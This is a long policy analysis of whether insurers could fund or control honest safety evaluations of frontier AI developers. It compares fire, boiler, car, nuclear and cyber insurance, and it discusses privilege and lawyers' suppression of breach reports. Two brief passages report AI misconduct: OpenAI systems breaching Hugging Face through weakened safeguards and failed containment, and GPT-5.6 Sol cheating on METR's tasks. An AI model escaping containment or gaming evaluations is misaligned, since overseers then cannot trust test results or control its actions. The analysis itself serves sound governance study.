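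If the chance of this happening is 1 in 100,000 a year, it adds $2,000 a year to the insurer's expected claims (1/100,000 × $200 million). The expected harm to society as a whole is $200,000 a year (1/100,000 × $20 billion), a hundred times as large. A safety measure that removed the risk for $5,000 a year would be worth the price to the public, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it. The insurer also wouldn't spend $500,000 to find out whether the chance was really 1 in 10,000, because the answer would change its expected claims by $18,000 a year.

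The limit also affects what the insurer wants evaluators to look for. The insurer wants to know how likely the developer is to cause a loss of $200 million. It has little use for an estimate of how much worse the harm could get, which may be what the public most wants to know.

The insurer's stake grows only in proportion to the policy limit. With a $2 billion limit, the same 1-in-100,000 risk would add $20,000 to expected claims, still far less than the cost of a serious evaluation. At some point the harm also exceeds what the insurer can pay. Weil concedes that for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

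He argues, however, that many precautions against ordinary losses also protect against catastrophes. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing, and closer monitoring of what AI agents do. An insurer worried about a $200 million cyberattack would want to know whether a model can break out of its test environment, and so would someone worried about a much larger attack. The argument seems right for risks that come in many sizes, but it probably works less well for a danger with no common, smaller version, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

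### Other reasons to settle for less

Even below the limit, an insurer may knowingly charge too little. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market might underprice their policies to win customers and to collect claims data that would help them beat their rivals later. The pressure to underprice is greatest in a *soft market*, when insurers compete aggressively for business. A developer that doesn't want a demanding evaluation can then go to an insurer that doesn't ask for one.

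A decade of claims records might not help the insurer tell these two developers apart, because the riskier one has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss. Trout accepts that insurers can't wait for data on new catastrophic risks, and says they usually respond by leaving the market.

An insurer that pays for a good evaluation may also help its competitors. Once it has quoted the safer developer $3.5 million, the developer can take that quote to a rival, who can offer $3.2 million without paying for an evaluation. Trout describes a similar problem when insurers spend money to make their customers safer, since a competitor can then offer those customers a lower premium.

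Insurers also pass on part of their risk. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers hand half of their premiums to reinsurers. If an insurer did the same with the $200 million policies but paid the full cost of the evaluations, it would get only half of the benefit. The reinsurer would have a reason to want the evaluations because it would get the other half, but it is a step further from the developer, and Trout and colleagues criticise reinsurers for allowing lax underwriting by the insurers they cover.

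The people who sell a policy can have different interests from the company that pays the claims. An *underwriting agent* designs and sells policies while other companies supply the capital. If an agent on a 15% commission sells the riskier developer a policy for a premium of $6 million, it earns $900,000, while the insurer behind it loses $4 million on average, plus the commission. A candid evaluation might have stopped the sale. The insurer can make part of the commission depend on later claims, but when claims are rare, most of the agent's bad policies will look profitable for years.

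The insurer's underwriters may face the same temptation. An underwriter who leaves the job after three years has about an 86% chance of never seeing a claim from the riskier developer, and may have earned a promotion for bringing in the premium. Trout reports a suggestion that underwriters underprice risks whose claims take years to arrive, and leave the consequences to their successors. Asbestos exposures in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, led to very costly lawsuits decades later.

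Some insurers may decide that they don't need to assess individual customers. If an insurer bases its premiums on revenue alone, the two developers pay the same even if an evaluation finds a difference between them. Trout and colleagues call revenue a crude measure of exposure and would prefer to track how much a customer uses AI.

But crude pricing can be profitable. Insurers measure profitability with the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums paid out in claims, which they typically want to be between 40% and 60%. In 2017, the year of the major WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4%. Trout takes this as a sign that cyber insurers price their risks fairly well in total, but adds that it is little evidence of how accurately they price each customer.

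The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI safety risks in ways that encourage companies to reduce them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even a crude premium rises with the scale of a company's activity, so it would discourage the industry from expanding too fast, although it wouldn't reward any one company for taking care. This is a reasonable defence of insurance, but an insurer that makes money by basing premiums on scale has little reason to commission a good evaluation.

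### Does insurance make the developer safer?

An insurer could price a risk perfectly without reducing it. Scholars use the term *regulation by insurance* for the idea that insurers reduce harm by pricing risk, monitoring their customers and setting conditions for them. In a 2025 article, Trout proposes a two-step framework for judging when this works.

He first asks how distorted the customer's incentives were before it bought insurance. A developer that already bore the full cost of the harm it caused, and judged the risks correctly, would take the right amount of care without an insurer, so insurance could only make it more careless. The more distorted a developer's incentives were, the more room an insurer has to improve them. He then asks whether the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that the policy creates.

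Suppose the riskier developer could lower its yearly chance of a $200 million loss from 5% to 3% by spending $3 million a year on security. This would save an average of $4 million a year (2% of $200 million), more than the security costs. A developer with no insurance and enough money to pay for the loss would therefore do it. Under a policy with a fixed premium, the insurer gets the saving, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the $3 million. If the insurer can verify the security work and takes $4 million off the yearly premium in return, the developer will do the work, but the discount only restores the incentive it had without insurance.

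Now suppose the developer could pay only $50 million before going bankrupt. Without insurance, the security work would save it $1 million a year (2% of $50 million), so it wouldn't spend $3 million on the work. It would if doing so earned a $4 million discount on its premium. Insurance would then make the developer safer than it would otherwise be, which Trout calls a *net regulatory effect*. But the insurer has to be able to check the work. The developer also needs some reason to buy the policy, since the premium would be at least $10 million a year without the discount, and the risk costs the developer only $2.5 million a year on average.

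Being judgment-proof is one of several distortions that Trout sees among frontier developers. They are also racing for market share. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while competitors get much of the benefit. A serious accident at one company would damage every developer's reputation, so each would like the others to pay for preventing it. Trout also thinks the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. He sees the most room for improvement in large accidents that harm people who aren't the company's customers, since market pressure does least to prevent those. He relies mainly on economic theory for his list of distortions and doesn't try to measure how much insurers could correct them.

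Trout thinks that how much of this potential insurers achieve depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the amount of competition. Competition has mixed effects. An evaluation is worth buying largely because the safer developer is free to leave. If both developers had to buy from a single insurer, it could charge each of them $6 million and break even without learning which was safer. But a single insurer wouldn't have to worry that a rival would benefit from its spending on safety, and Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses. Insurers could also reduce their losses by making customers harder to sue, which wouldn't make them safer.

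Trout expects insurers to make more effort on large policies, and the profit formula partly explains why. If the limit were $2 million instead of $200 million, the two developers' expected claims would be $20,000 and $100,000 a year. No insurer would spend $500,000 to tell them apart. A good evaluation costs about the same whatever the limit, so a large policy can cover the cost when a small one can't.

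Large policies also matter more to an insurer than their average cost would suggest. A single $200 million claim can turn a good year into a bad one, and if an insurer's capital falls too low, regulators intervene and can eventually take control of the company. Trout says, based on conversations with people in the industry, that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Large corporate customers often want safety audits and technical advice included with their coverage. He also cites studies suggesting that pollution insurance reduced large accidents such as oil spills but did little about small, frequent pollution, or even made it worse.

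Trout goes further and argues that insurers are well suited to rare and severe risks, because a large enough stake pushes them to model the danger and monitor the customer. The apparent conflict with Weil's concession about extreme catastrophes arises mostly because the two are discussing different sizes of harm. Trout counts losses above $100 million as catastrophic, while Weil has in mind harms that could run to trillions. Insurers commonly plan for losses they expect once in 100 or 250 years. The riskier developer's 1-in-20 chance of a $200 million loss is well within that range, but a 1-in-100,000 chance is far outside it.

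An insurer can also deal with a large risk by refusing to cover it. Trout notes that insurers often add exclusions or lower limits for catastrophic risks, partly to keep their losses steady from year to year. Once a policy excludes a kind of harm, the insurer expects to pay no claims for that harm and no longer has a financial reason to find out how likely it is.

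## What happened when insurers paid for testing in other industries?

Supporters of insurance for frontier AI also point to several industries where accidents became rarer after insurers began testing products or inspecting sites. Most accounts of these cases only compare conditions before and after the insurers arrived, so they don't show how much of the improvement the insurers caused. They also don't show whether the testers stayed honest because of the insurers' money, the insurers' control over them, or something else.

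An early example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a policyholder-owned fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment while the city grew tenfold. All three have worked for the AI Underwriting Company, two of them as founders. In another article, Trout explains why an insurer might do more to reduce fire risk than a homeowner would. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner has little reason to pay for that protection. An insurer that covers most of the street gets most of that benefit.

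That insurer covered both the people who might start a fire and their neighbours. An insurer that covers only an AI developer has a weaker position, because it pays for harm to outsiders only if they can sue the developer and win.

### Who kept Underwriters Laboratories honest?

Both sides of the argument about AI verifiers cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in support. Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products, and its mark appears on billions of them. People who want the government to license private verifiers for AI, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), take this as proof that a certifier can stay honest when the companies it tests pay it.

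Weil replies that UL earned its authority earlier, in the decades after 1894 when it answered to the fire insurers who had backed it from the start. But he doesn't say when that period ended, when manufacturers began paying, or whether insurers still controlled the laboratory at that point.

The order of events matters for Weil's claim. If insurers kept control long after manufacturers started paying, UL's history suggests that control matters more than payment. This would suit Weil's proposal, since a developer would also pay for its own evaluation indirectly, through the premium. If insurers stopped paying and gave up control at the same time, and UL's tests stayed strict, the example favours the IVO side, although UL would have had an established reputation to protect by then. Weil doesn't compare the strictness of UL's tests, or the number of fires caused by approved products, before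 and after the change, so the history he gives is consistent with his claim but doesn't establish it.

He argues that UL still works now that manufacturers pay for its tests because the buyer of an electrical appliance is usually also the person it would hurt. Buyers therefore want safe products, and manufacturers pay for rigorous tests to satisfy them. He expects this to fail for AI because many of the victims wouldn't be customers.

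This explanation is only partly convincing, because few shoppers could tell a strict safety mark from a lenient one, and an electrical fire in one flat can spread to the rest of the building. Another possibility is that insurers still help keep UL honest without funding it. They pay when buildings burn, so they have a reason to notice if approved products keep starting fires. Egan-Jones may have had a similar effect on S&P's credit ratings, even though issuers kept paying S&P.

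### Boilers and factory machinery

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. The boiler's owner paid for the inspection through the premium, but the inspector worked for the insurer. The findings went to both the owner, who could repair the boiler, and the insurer, who could refuse to cover it. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection systems behind boiler safety, and says they also made aviation cover conditional on airworthy aircraft and qualified pilots.

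Devanney writes in a personal newsletter that insurance and inspection soon became separate organisations in some places, and that Germany's inspection bodies, the TÜVs, have to compete for business. An inspector can lose customers by being too strict or let dangerous boilers through by being too lax. He thinks the system has worked well. Modern boilers have an excellent safety record even though they run at close to 300 bar, compared with about 10 bar for the boilers on the *Sultana*, a steamboat that exploded in 1865.

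If Devanney is right, boilers became safe partly under inspectors who competed for customers, the arrangement Weil distrusts. Better materials and designs must account for some of the improvement, so it can't settle whether Weil is right. Competition may also do less damage when failures are obvious. A boiler that explodes soon after an inspection embarrasses the inspector, whereas the Gujarat auditors could report false pollution readings for years without anyone noticing.

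In the 1910s, workers' compensation laws made American employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. He credits better technology as well as better safety practices, and some of the new machinery would presumably have arrived without insurers. The Depression and a world war also changed who worked in factories and what the factories produced. The case still illustrates Trout's point that insurers put more effort into preventing accidents when the law is clear about who has to pay for them.

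### Why car insurers rate cars they don't make

American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, almost a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The IIHS publishes ratings of how well cars protect people in a crash, and car makers neither choose the tester nor pay it.

Insurers give this information away because a public rating can move buyers towards safer cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve the others. Every insurer then pays fewer claims. A secret rating would help an insurer set its premiums but would not make cars safer. The shared benefit also explains why insurers split the cost of the institute, because an insurer with a tenth of the market that paid for all the tests would get only about a tenth of the savings.

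One of the institute's ratings covers how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians. Buyers get little direct benefit from this, but insurers care about it because nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so an injured pedestrian's claim ends up with an insurer. This may be the closest parallel to AI systems harming people who don't use them.

Trout and colleagues say these efforts contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. But the institute didn't exist until 1959, and roads, medicine and government rules improved too. The same article credits the institute with lobbying for airbags, which insurers got partly by persuading the government to require them.

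The car insurers that fund the IIHS mostly cover drivers, whereas Weil wants insurers to cover AI developers, the equivalent of car makers. In a closer copy of the IIHS, the insurers of businesses that *use* AI would jointly pay for public tests of the models. Those insurers would have a reason to publish the results, because doing so would help their customers choose safer models. A developer's insurer would have less reason to publish results that might help someone sue the developer.

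### Inspecting nuclear plants

Nuclear power probably has the most in common with frontier AI. In both industries, a few companies operate a technology whose worst accidents could cost far more than they can pay. American power companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, and the government covered losses above what private insurers would pay.

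Insurers pooled their money to offer liability cover for American nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the reactors, describes American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) as the only pool offering this cover. Power companies pay for ANI's inspections through their premiums, but they can't shop around for a more lenient pool. Such shopping around makes it risky to let companies choose their own auditors.

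ANI has its own engineers. Seth Breitmaier, interviewed by the insurance broker WTW (2026), has worked at ANI for 15 years in engineering and fire protection roles. According to Trout, ANI inspects each site and gives it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

These ratings seem informative, because they correlate with NRC reports and with a safety index that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspectorate, usually keeps private. But the correlation doesn't show that ANI's engineers reached their conclusions independently, since they can read the NRC's reports. It also doesn't show that the surcharges changed how anyone ran a plant.

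Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies, covers some of their losses. In 1981 it covered the cost of replacement electricity if an accident shut down a reactor. It paid nothing for the first 26 weeks. Members then bore at least 10% of the expected cost for the next year and at least 55% for the year after that. An accident would therefore have cost an operator a lot of money even with insurance, which gave it a financial reason to be careful even before any inspection.

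Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' share of the credit is hard to estimate, because over the same decades the NRC could order a plant to shut down and INPO's inspectors could compare each operator with the rest of the industry. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, describes a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies, which seems a fairer account. But that partnership also means that no group of American plants had the regulator without the insurers, so there is no comparison that would show what the insurers added.

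Fear of a huge loss may not have driven the insurers' efforts either. In 1981, analysts calculated that the worst single accident would have cost the pool $460 million in 1980, half of it reinsured abroad. The other half came to about 4% of one year's profits for the American insurers in their sample. The annual reports of ANI's members barely mentioned the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Having a permanent organisation with its own engineers and no competitors may have mattered more than the size of any one insurer's stake.

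### Did insurers predict accidents better than the government?

Trout also argues that nuclear insurers estimated the risk well. By his account, they estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one per 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 study of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

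The 1-in-400 figure comes from a 1981 technical report, not from an announcement by insurers. The report's analysts were designing an insurance pool for the cost of decommissioning reactors, and they worked backwards from existing premiums. ANI charged an average of $380,000 a year per reactor for liability cover. Subtracting 30% for expenses leaves $266,000 for claims. The analysts assumed that a major accident would cost the pool between $73 million and $93 million on average, so the premiums would cover one accident about every 275 to 350 reactor-years. They then adjusted for investment income, refunds and other details, and made a similar calculation for property insurance. They settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

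This is less impressive because the analysts used premiums from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, American light-water reactors (the standard commercial type) had run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident bad enough to close a reactor permanently. Anyone could have used that record to calculate a rate of about one such accident per 500 reactor-years.

The two estimates also measure different things. The government's 1 in 20,000 was the chance of the reactor core melting, while the insurers' premiums covered any accident that led to a large claim. The government's researchers assumed that major damage to the plant was much more likely than the accidents they were studying, so part of the fiftyfold gap comes from comparing a rarer event with a more common one.

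A better comparison uses prices from before the accident. In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, the economist Wood (1981) revisits a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, prepared in 1973 for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. The first $1 million of cover for a typical reactor cost $32,500 a year. The price per million fell steeply after that, to $1,000 for cover between $40 million and the $95 million limit.

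Denenberg assumed that 42% of the premium went to expenses, leaving $580 of each $1,000 to pay claims. An insurer that collects $580 a year to cover a $1 million loss breaks even if the chance of the loss in a given year is about 1 in 1,700. For a loss the size of Three Mile Island's, where claimants settled for $25 million, Wood calculates a chance of about 1 in 1,060. The government study implied a chance of 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly.

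The accident came after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of such an accident by then would have been only 1.5% if the government's figure was right, and about 38% if the insurers' was. One accident is therefore enough to make the government's estimate look implausible, but it can't confirm the insurers' estimate, which, if wrong, was probably too low.

Wood also gives reasons to doubt that the premiums show what insurers believed. The insurers had no useful loss records and set prices by judgment. The pool gave its members opportunities to collude on price, and they may also have charged extra for taking on an unusual risk. The pool's general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million of cover. The 1-in-1,700 figure could therefore reflect a minimum price more than a judgment about reactors. This problem affects the 1-in-1,060 figure less,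 because at that level the price was still falling as the size of the loss increased. Any insurer that adds a large safety margin will look farsighted if the official estimate turns out to be much too low.

In the nuclear industry, companies with money at stake were less optimistic than the government's experts, and events supported the companies' view. This does not establish Trout's stronger claim that nuclear insurance pricing was "remarkably accurate" as early as the 1970s, but it is still encouraging for AI, where insurers would again have to set prices before many accidents had happened.

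The history of nuclear insurance doesn't show that insurers could judge the worst accidents or tell safe plants from dangerous ones. In 1973 they sold no cover above $95 million. Wood points out that they may have thought larger accidents likely, or may only have been unable to spread the risk. Premiums at the time varied mainly with the size of the reactor and the people and property around it. Premiums set this way can be about right for the whole industry without giving any one operator a reason to take more care.

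### Studies that measured an effect

Jin and Vasserman's study of monitored drivers provides more direct evidence because it separates two effects that are easy to confuse. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, which helped the insurer set its prices but didn't prevent any crashes. Those who signed up also improved by 30%, which did prevent crashes. The insurer ran the monitoring, and the public didn't need to see the results for the scheme to work.

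The 30% figure applies only to drivers who volunteered, and those who refused might have changed less. Auto insurers also get new driving data every day, so they can quickly see whether a customer has improved. An insurer would have far less evidence for judging an AI developer's precautions against a rare catastrophe.

Studies of pollution insurance disagree about whether it reduces harm. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) asked whether private insurers reduce accidents by charging more for riskier underground storage tanks, and Trout cites their work as evidence that insurance reduces serious leaks. In China, Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs of moral hazard, as companies' environmental performance was worse when they bought pollution liability insurance. Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) also studied the Chinese insurance, and Trout reads their results as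 showing a weak improvement at best.

The studies fit Trout's explanation that insurers work harder to prevent large losses, but they differ in more than the size of the losses. They come from countries with different courts, regulators and insurers. An insurer can also find out how old a tank is and charge accordingly, while a factory's daily emissions depend on what its managers do when nobody is checking. Whether insurance helped or did harm may have depended on whether the insurer could see the risk and price it. If so, Trout's explanation would overstate the promise of insurance for AI catastrophes, which would be large and rare but also very hard to see in advance.

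We can also learn little about the most extreme AI risks from leaking tanks. A leak is serious for the people nearby, but the damage is local, and insurers have seen many leaks before.

### What the successes had in common

In these industries, insurers or their testers could examine the thing that might cause harm, and someone could act on what they found. In most, accidents were also common enough to expose a bad test. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

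| What insurers or their testers examined | How they got access | Whether ordinary accidents could expose a bad test | Who could act on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Products are on general sale | Yes | Buyers and fire insurers |
| Cars | Cars are on general sale | Yes | Buyers, car makers and the government |
| Boilers | The owner wanted cover | Yes | The insurer and the owner |
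| Nuclear plants | The law required insurance | Rarely | The insurer, the regulator and the industry's inspectorate |
| Monitored drivers | The driver agreed, for a possible discount | Yes | The insurer and the driver |
| Frontier AI | The developer must agree, unless the model's weights are public | For ordinary harms, but not for catastrophes | The developer and its customers, and in some places a regulator |

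Access is the clearest difference. The IIHS can test a car without asking its maker, because anyone can buy one. AI evaluators can do the same with downloadable models, as METR has done. Anyone can also pay to use most closed models, but a customer can't test one before release, switch off its safeguards or inspect the company's internal systems. Nuclear insurers had a similar access problem, which the requirement to buy insurance solved.

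ANI's other advantage over a typical insurer is that its customers can't leave for a more lenient one. Without a similar rule or a single pool, AI insurers could face the same pressure to be lenient that Weil fears for IVOs. He acknowledges that bearing risk isn't enough to make an insurer a good verifier. He thinks the insurance must also be compulsory, leave some of the loss with the insured company, and have enough capital behind it to pay claims.

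AI systems are easier to test than nuclear reactors. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, whereas nobody can safely push a working reactor towards a meltdown. Smaller incidents also provide information. Weil notes that when OpenAI's systems breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same failures he would expect in a much worse accident. An insurer could learn from many such tests and incidents without waiting for a catastrophe.

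But these tests are useful only if the system behaves in them as it would elsewhere. A car in a crash laboratory does, but an AI model may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. For frontier AI, insurers would have to pay for research into better tests as well as the tests themselves, as fire insurers once did for electricity.

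## Why have some insurers settled for weak assessments?

A liability insurer pays when its customer harms someone who can win compensation. It can therefore save money by preventing accidents, or by making it harder for victims to prove that the customer was at fault. Trout considers the second the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, because people are hurt just as badly and are less likely to be compensated.

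Suppose a software company has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, all of it insured (these figures are invented). If the victims can obtain the company's records, they have an 80% chance of winning in court, so the insurer's expected claims are $1.6 million a year. Spending $500,000 a year on better security for the company would halve the chance of an accident and save the insurer $800,000 a year. The insurer could instead spend $100,000 a year on lawyers who make sure that nobody writes down anything damaging. If this halved the victims' chance of winning, it would also save $800,000 a year, at a fifth of the cost.

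The insurer has no reason to pay for both the lawyers and better security. Once the lawyers have cut expected claims to $800,000, better security would save the insurer only another $400,000, which is less than better security would cost. So the insurer hires only the lawyers, and the expected harm stays at $2 million a year instead of falling to $1 million.

An insurer in this position may not want a candid assessment either. A report that lists the company's weaknesses would help the insurer set a premium, but a victim could later use the same report to show that the company knew about the weaknesses and did nothing.

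Liability insurers don't always do worse than other insurers at preventing harm. Some American states make drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries regardless of fault, while in others the injured have to sue. According to Trout, researchers who compared the two systems found no conclusive difference in accident rates. But a car crash leaves dented cars and witnesses, whereas much of the useful evidence after a break-in to a computer network is whatever the investigators choose to write down. The same will often be true of AI incidents.

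### Why cyber insurers rely on questionnaires

Cyber insurers cover a company's own losses from an attack, such as lost income and investigation costs, and lawsuits by people whose data the attackers stole. The industry standard for assessing customers has been a long questionnaire that the customer fills in, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. In theory, adverse selection should push these insurers to inspect each customer closely.

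The questionnaires often don't show how a company has set up its defences. For example, an insurer might ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company that requires it of office staff, but not of the contractor who runs its servers, might truthfully answer yes. The insurer would then treat that company much like one that requires it of everyone.

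Insurers could send in specialists instead, and some have partnered with technology firms to do this. But clients and the brokers who arrange insurance for them pressed insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor with a shorter form.

This is a problem for the idea that insurers should hire the evaluators of frontier AI. In Gujarat, factories could choose a lenient auditor. Cyber insurance customers can't choose the insurer's assessor, but they can similarly choose an insurer that doesn't assess much.

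Insurers couldn't measure security well, so they based premiums mostly on the customer's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that companies often got no discount for improving their security, so they had little financial reason to do it.

Crude pricing lasted partly because it didn't ruin any insurers for a long time. Trout reports that among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% paid out more in claims than they collected in premiums. Ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, then surged. Insurers had not expected this, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

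Trout blames the surge mostly on the pandemic, when companies moved to remote work before their security was ready. Schwarcz and Wolff date its start to 2019, so the pandemic probably can't explain all of it. Insurers had trouble deciding which safeguards to demand in response. Their claims records often didn't show which safeguards a customer had in place when the attackers got in, partly because of lawyers the insurers themselves had supplied.

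### The lawyers who answer the hotline

When a company with cyber insurance discovers a break-in, it calls its insurer's hotline, and the person who answers usually works for a law firm. The law firm recommends technical investigators from the insurer's panel of approved firms and often hires them on the company's behalf.

In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) traced how this system works by interviewing 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry, and by compiling the panels of 24 cyber insurers from the insurers' websites. They presented their twelve claims at an online workshop where practitioners could dispute them, and as a result dropped one, that investigators are often replaced midway through a case.

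Four law firms, 6% of the total, held 38% of the panel relationships with insurers, and the busiest worked with about 80% of the insurers. Investigators typically gave a discount of around 30% to get on a panel. The arrangement helps small companies that have no plan for an attack, because they get experienced people quickly at a price agreed in advance.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) looks more closely at what the lawyers do once they are in charge. All three authors also worked on *Lessons Lost*, and the two papers appear to use the same 69 interviews, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

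None of the 23 lawyers whose answers the study analysed always encouraged investigators to write a final report on the break-in. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. Lawyers who specialised in these cases and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to say this. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

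When a report does exist, lawyers have usually shaped it. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers also said they were unlikely to request a report if the company's security had been extremely poor. The companies with the most to learn are therefore the least likely to have a report, and anyone who studied only the existing reports would overestimate the quality of corporate security.

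Investigators have good reason to go along with this because the same few law firms can send them a steady supply of work. One told the researchers that he saw the lawyer as the most important client, and that his firm trained new case managers to put the lawyer's wishes ahead of the breached company's. A lawyer said that investigators readily do whatever his side tells them. The pressure again comes from repeat business, but the difference that matters for AI is that the insurer was already covering the investigator's fee. Investigators still had a reason to write less, and insurers didn't get candid reports because they had left the lawyers in charge of what the investigators wrote.

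Interviews can't establish how common these practices are or how many later attacks they made possible. Woods and colleagues weren't confident that the people they interviewed could judge the effect on security, partly because people don't like to blame their own profession. Most of the lawyers thought companies were as likely to follow oral advice as written advice. Many investigators disagreed, arguing that technical staff need something in writing to get a budget from their managers.

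### How legal privilege discourages written reports

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called *discovery*. Two rules let a company withhold some of them. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, including a lawyer's exchanges with a consultant whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. *Work-product immunity* protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

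A company that investigates a break-in only to repair its network gets neither protection. So it has a reason to make the investigation look like legal work, which is easier if a lawyer hires the investigator, joins the important calls and limits who sees the findings.

Capital One, an American bank, tried this in 2019 after a hacker stole the data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering the theft, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a thorough report on how the attack had unfolded, which defences had failed and what the bank should fix.

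In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the attack to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the attack, and it had shared the report with technical and management staff. The court decided that the bank had failed to show that, without a lawsuit, it would have commissioned a substantially different report or none at all.

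Many lawyers concluded that the more useful a report was to the company, the harder it would be to keep privileged. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of his cases produced a written report before the ruling, and that fewer than 25% do now. Others began to hire investigators who had never worked with the company, leave out recommendations, or share the findings with only a few executives. These steps strengthen the claim to privilege but make it harder for the company to prevent the next attack.

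AI evaluations before release are more like the security tests that companies commission before a breach, which privilege rarely covers. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years, but a court refused to allow it because the audits were a normal part of running the business.

Some lawyers responded by toning down these assessments too. After one set of terrible results, a lawyer told the testers, "we don't want a final report, just keep this in draft form". Still, Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that worries about confidentiality had much effect on security work before a breach. Most of the people they asked thought the value of finding a weakness outweighed the small chance that a plaintiff would later use the report. This is mildly encouraging for AI, though a developer that could face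 billions of dollars in claims might weigh that chance differently.

### Why insurers accepted less information

After a break-in, insurers almost never received anything in writing from the investigators and usually got a phone call from the lawyers instead. One broker described lawyers who presented slides to insurers but refused to hand over copies or let anyone photograph the screen. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

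Insurers had a financial reason to settle for weak assessments. A company that shows a privileged report to an outsider may lose the privilege, which would let the people suing the company read the report. The insurer would often be paying for that lawsuit. The report might help it set thousands of future premiums more accurately, but that benefit is spread out and uncertain, while the extra cost would fall on a claim it already has.

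Some insurers also feared that customers would leave if they asked for more. Others wouldn't have known what to do with a forensic report. Underwriters tended to want the reports, while claims staff were less interested. "Every carrier is dying for data, they just don't know what data they need," one person in the industry told Schwarcz and colleagues. Another admitted that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the company had rebuilt its underwriting model from that person's understanding of the problem, without real data.

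The fear of losing privilege may have been exaggerated. Under the *common interest* doctrine, parties who share a legal interest can exchange privileged material without losing the protection, and courts have generally applied this to liability insurers. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided whether the doctrine also covers cyber insurers. They suggest that the question may seldom have come up because insurers accepted the lawyers' view that sharing material would forfeit privilege.

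Insurers probably had more power to get information than they used. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the company and its lawyer handed the report over. Another had drafted a policy requiring customers to share every report their investigators produced, but hadn't yet pushed customers to accept it. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers start with reports on minor incidents, since few such incidents end up in court.

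### Insurers of directors and employers

As in cyber insurance, insurers have done little to change their customers' behavior in directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when, for example, shareholders sue a company's leaders for misleading them. According to Trout, a 2006 article by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith shows that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

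Some insurers have probably settled for weak assessments partly because the executives they would need to watch also help choose the company's insurer. The leaders of an AI developer would have the same influence if an insurer wanted to examine how they decide whether a model is safe to release.

Employment practices insurance covers employers against claims such as discrimination. By Trout's account, Shauhin Talesh (2015) found that insurers in this line mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to encourage a healthy workplace. The two goals can overlap, since an employer that investigates complaints properly may prevent both harassment and lawsuits. But an employer can improve its paperwork without treating anybody better, and an insurer that judges its advice by the number of claims may not notice the difference.

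An insurer could similarly reward an AI developer for having a safety policy and a record of following it, whether or not the policy makes the system safer. The developer could then use an evaluation as part of its legal defence, and the insurer would have no strong reason to ask whether the tests were any good.

### Will AI insurers repeat the pattern?

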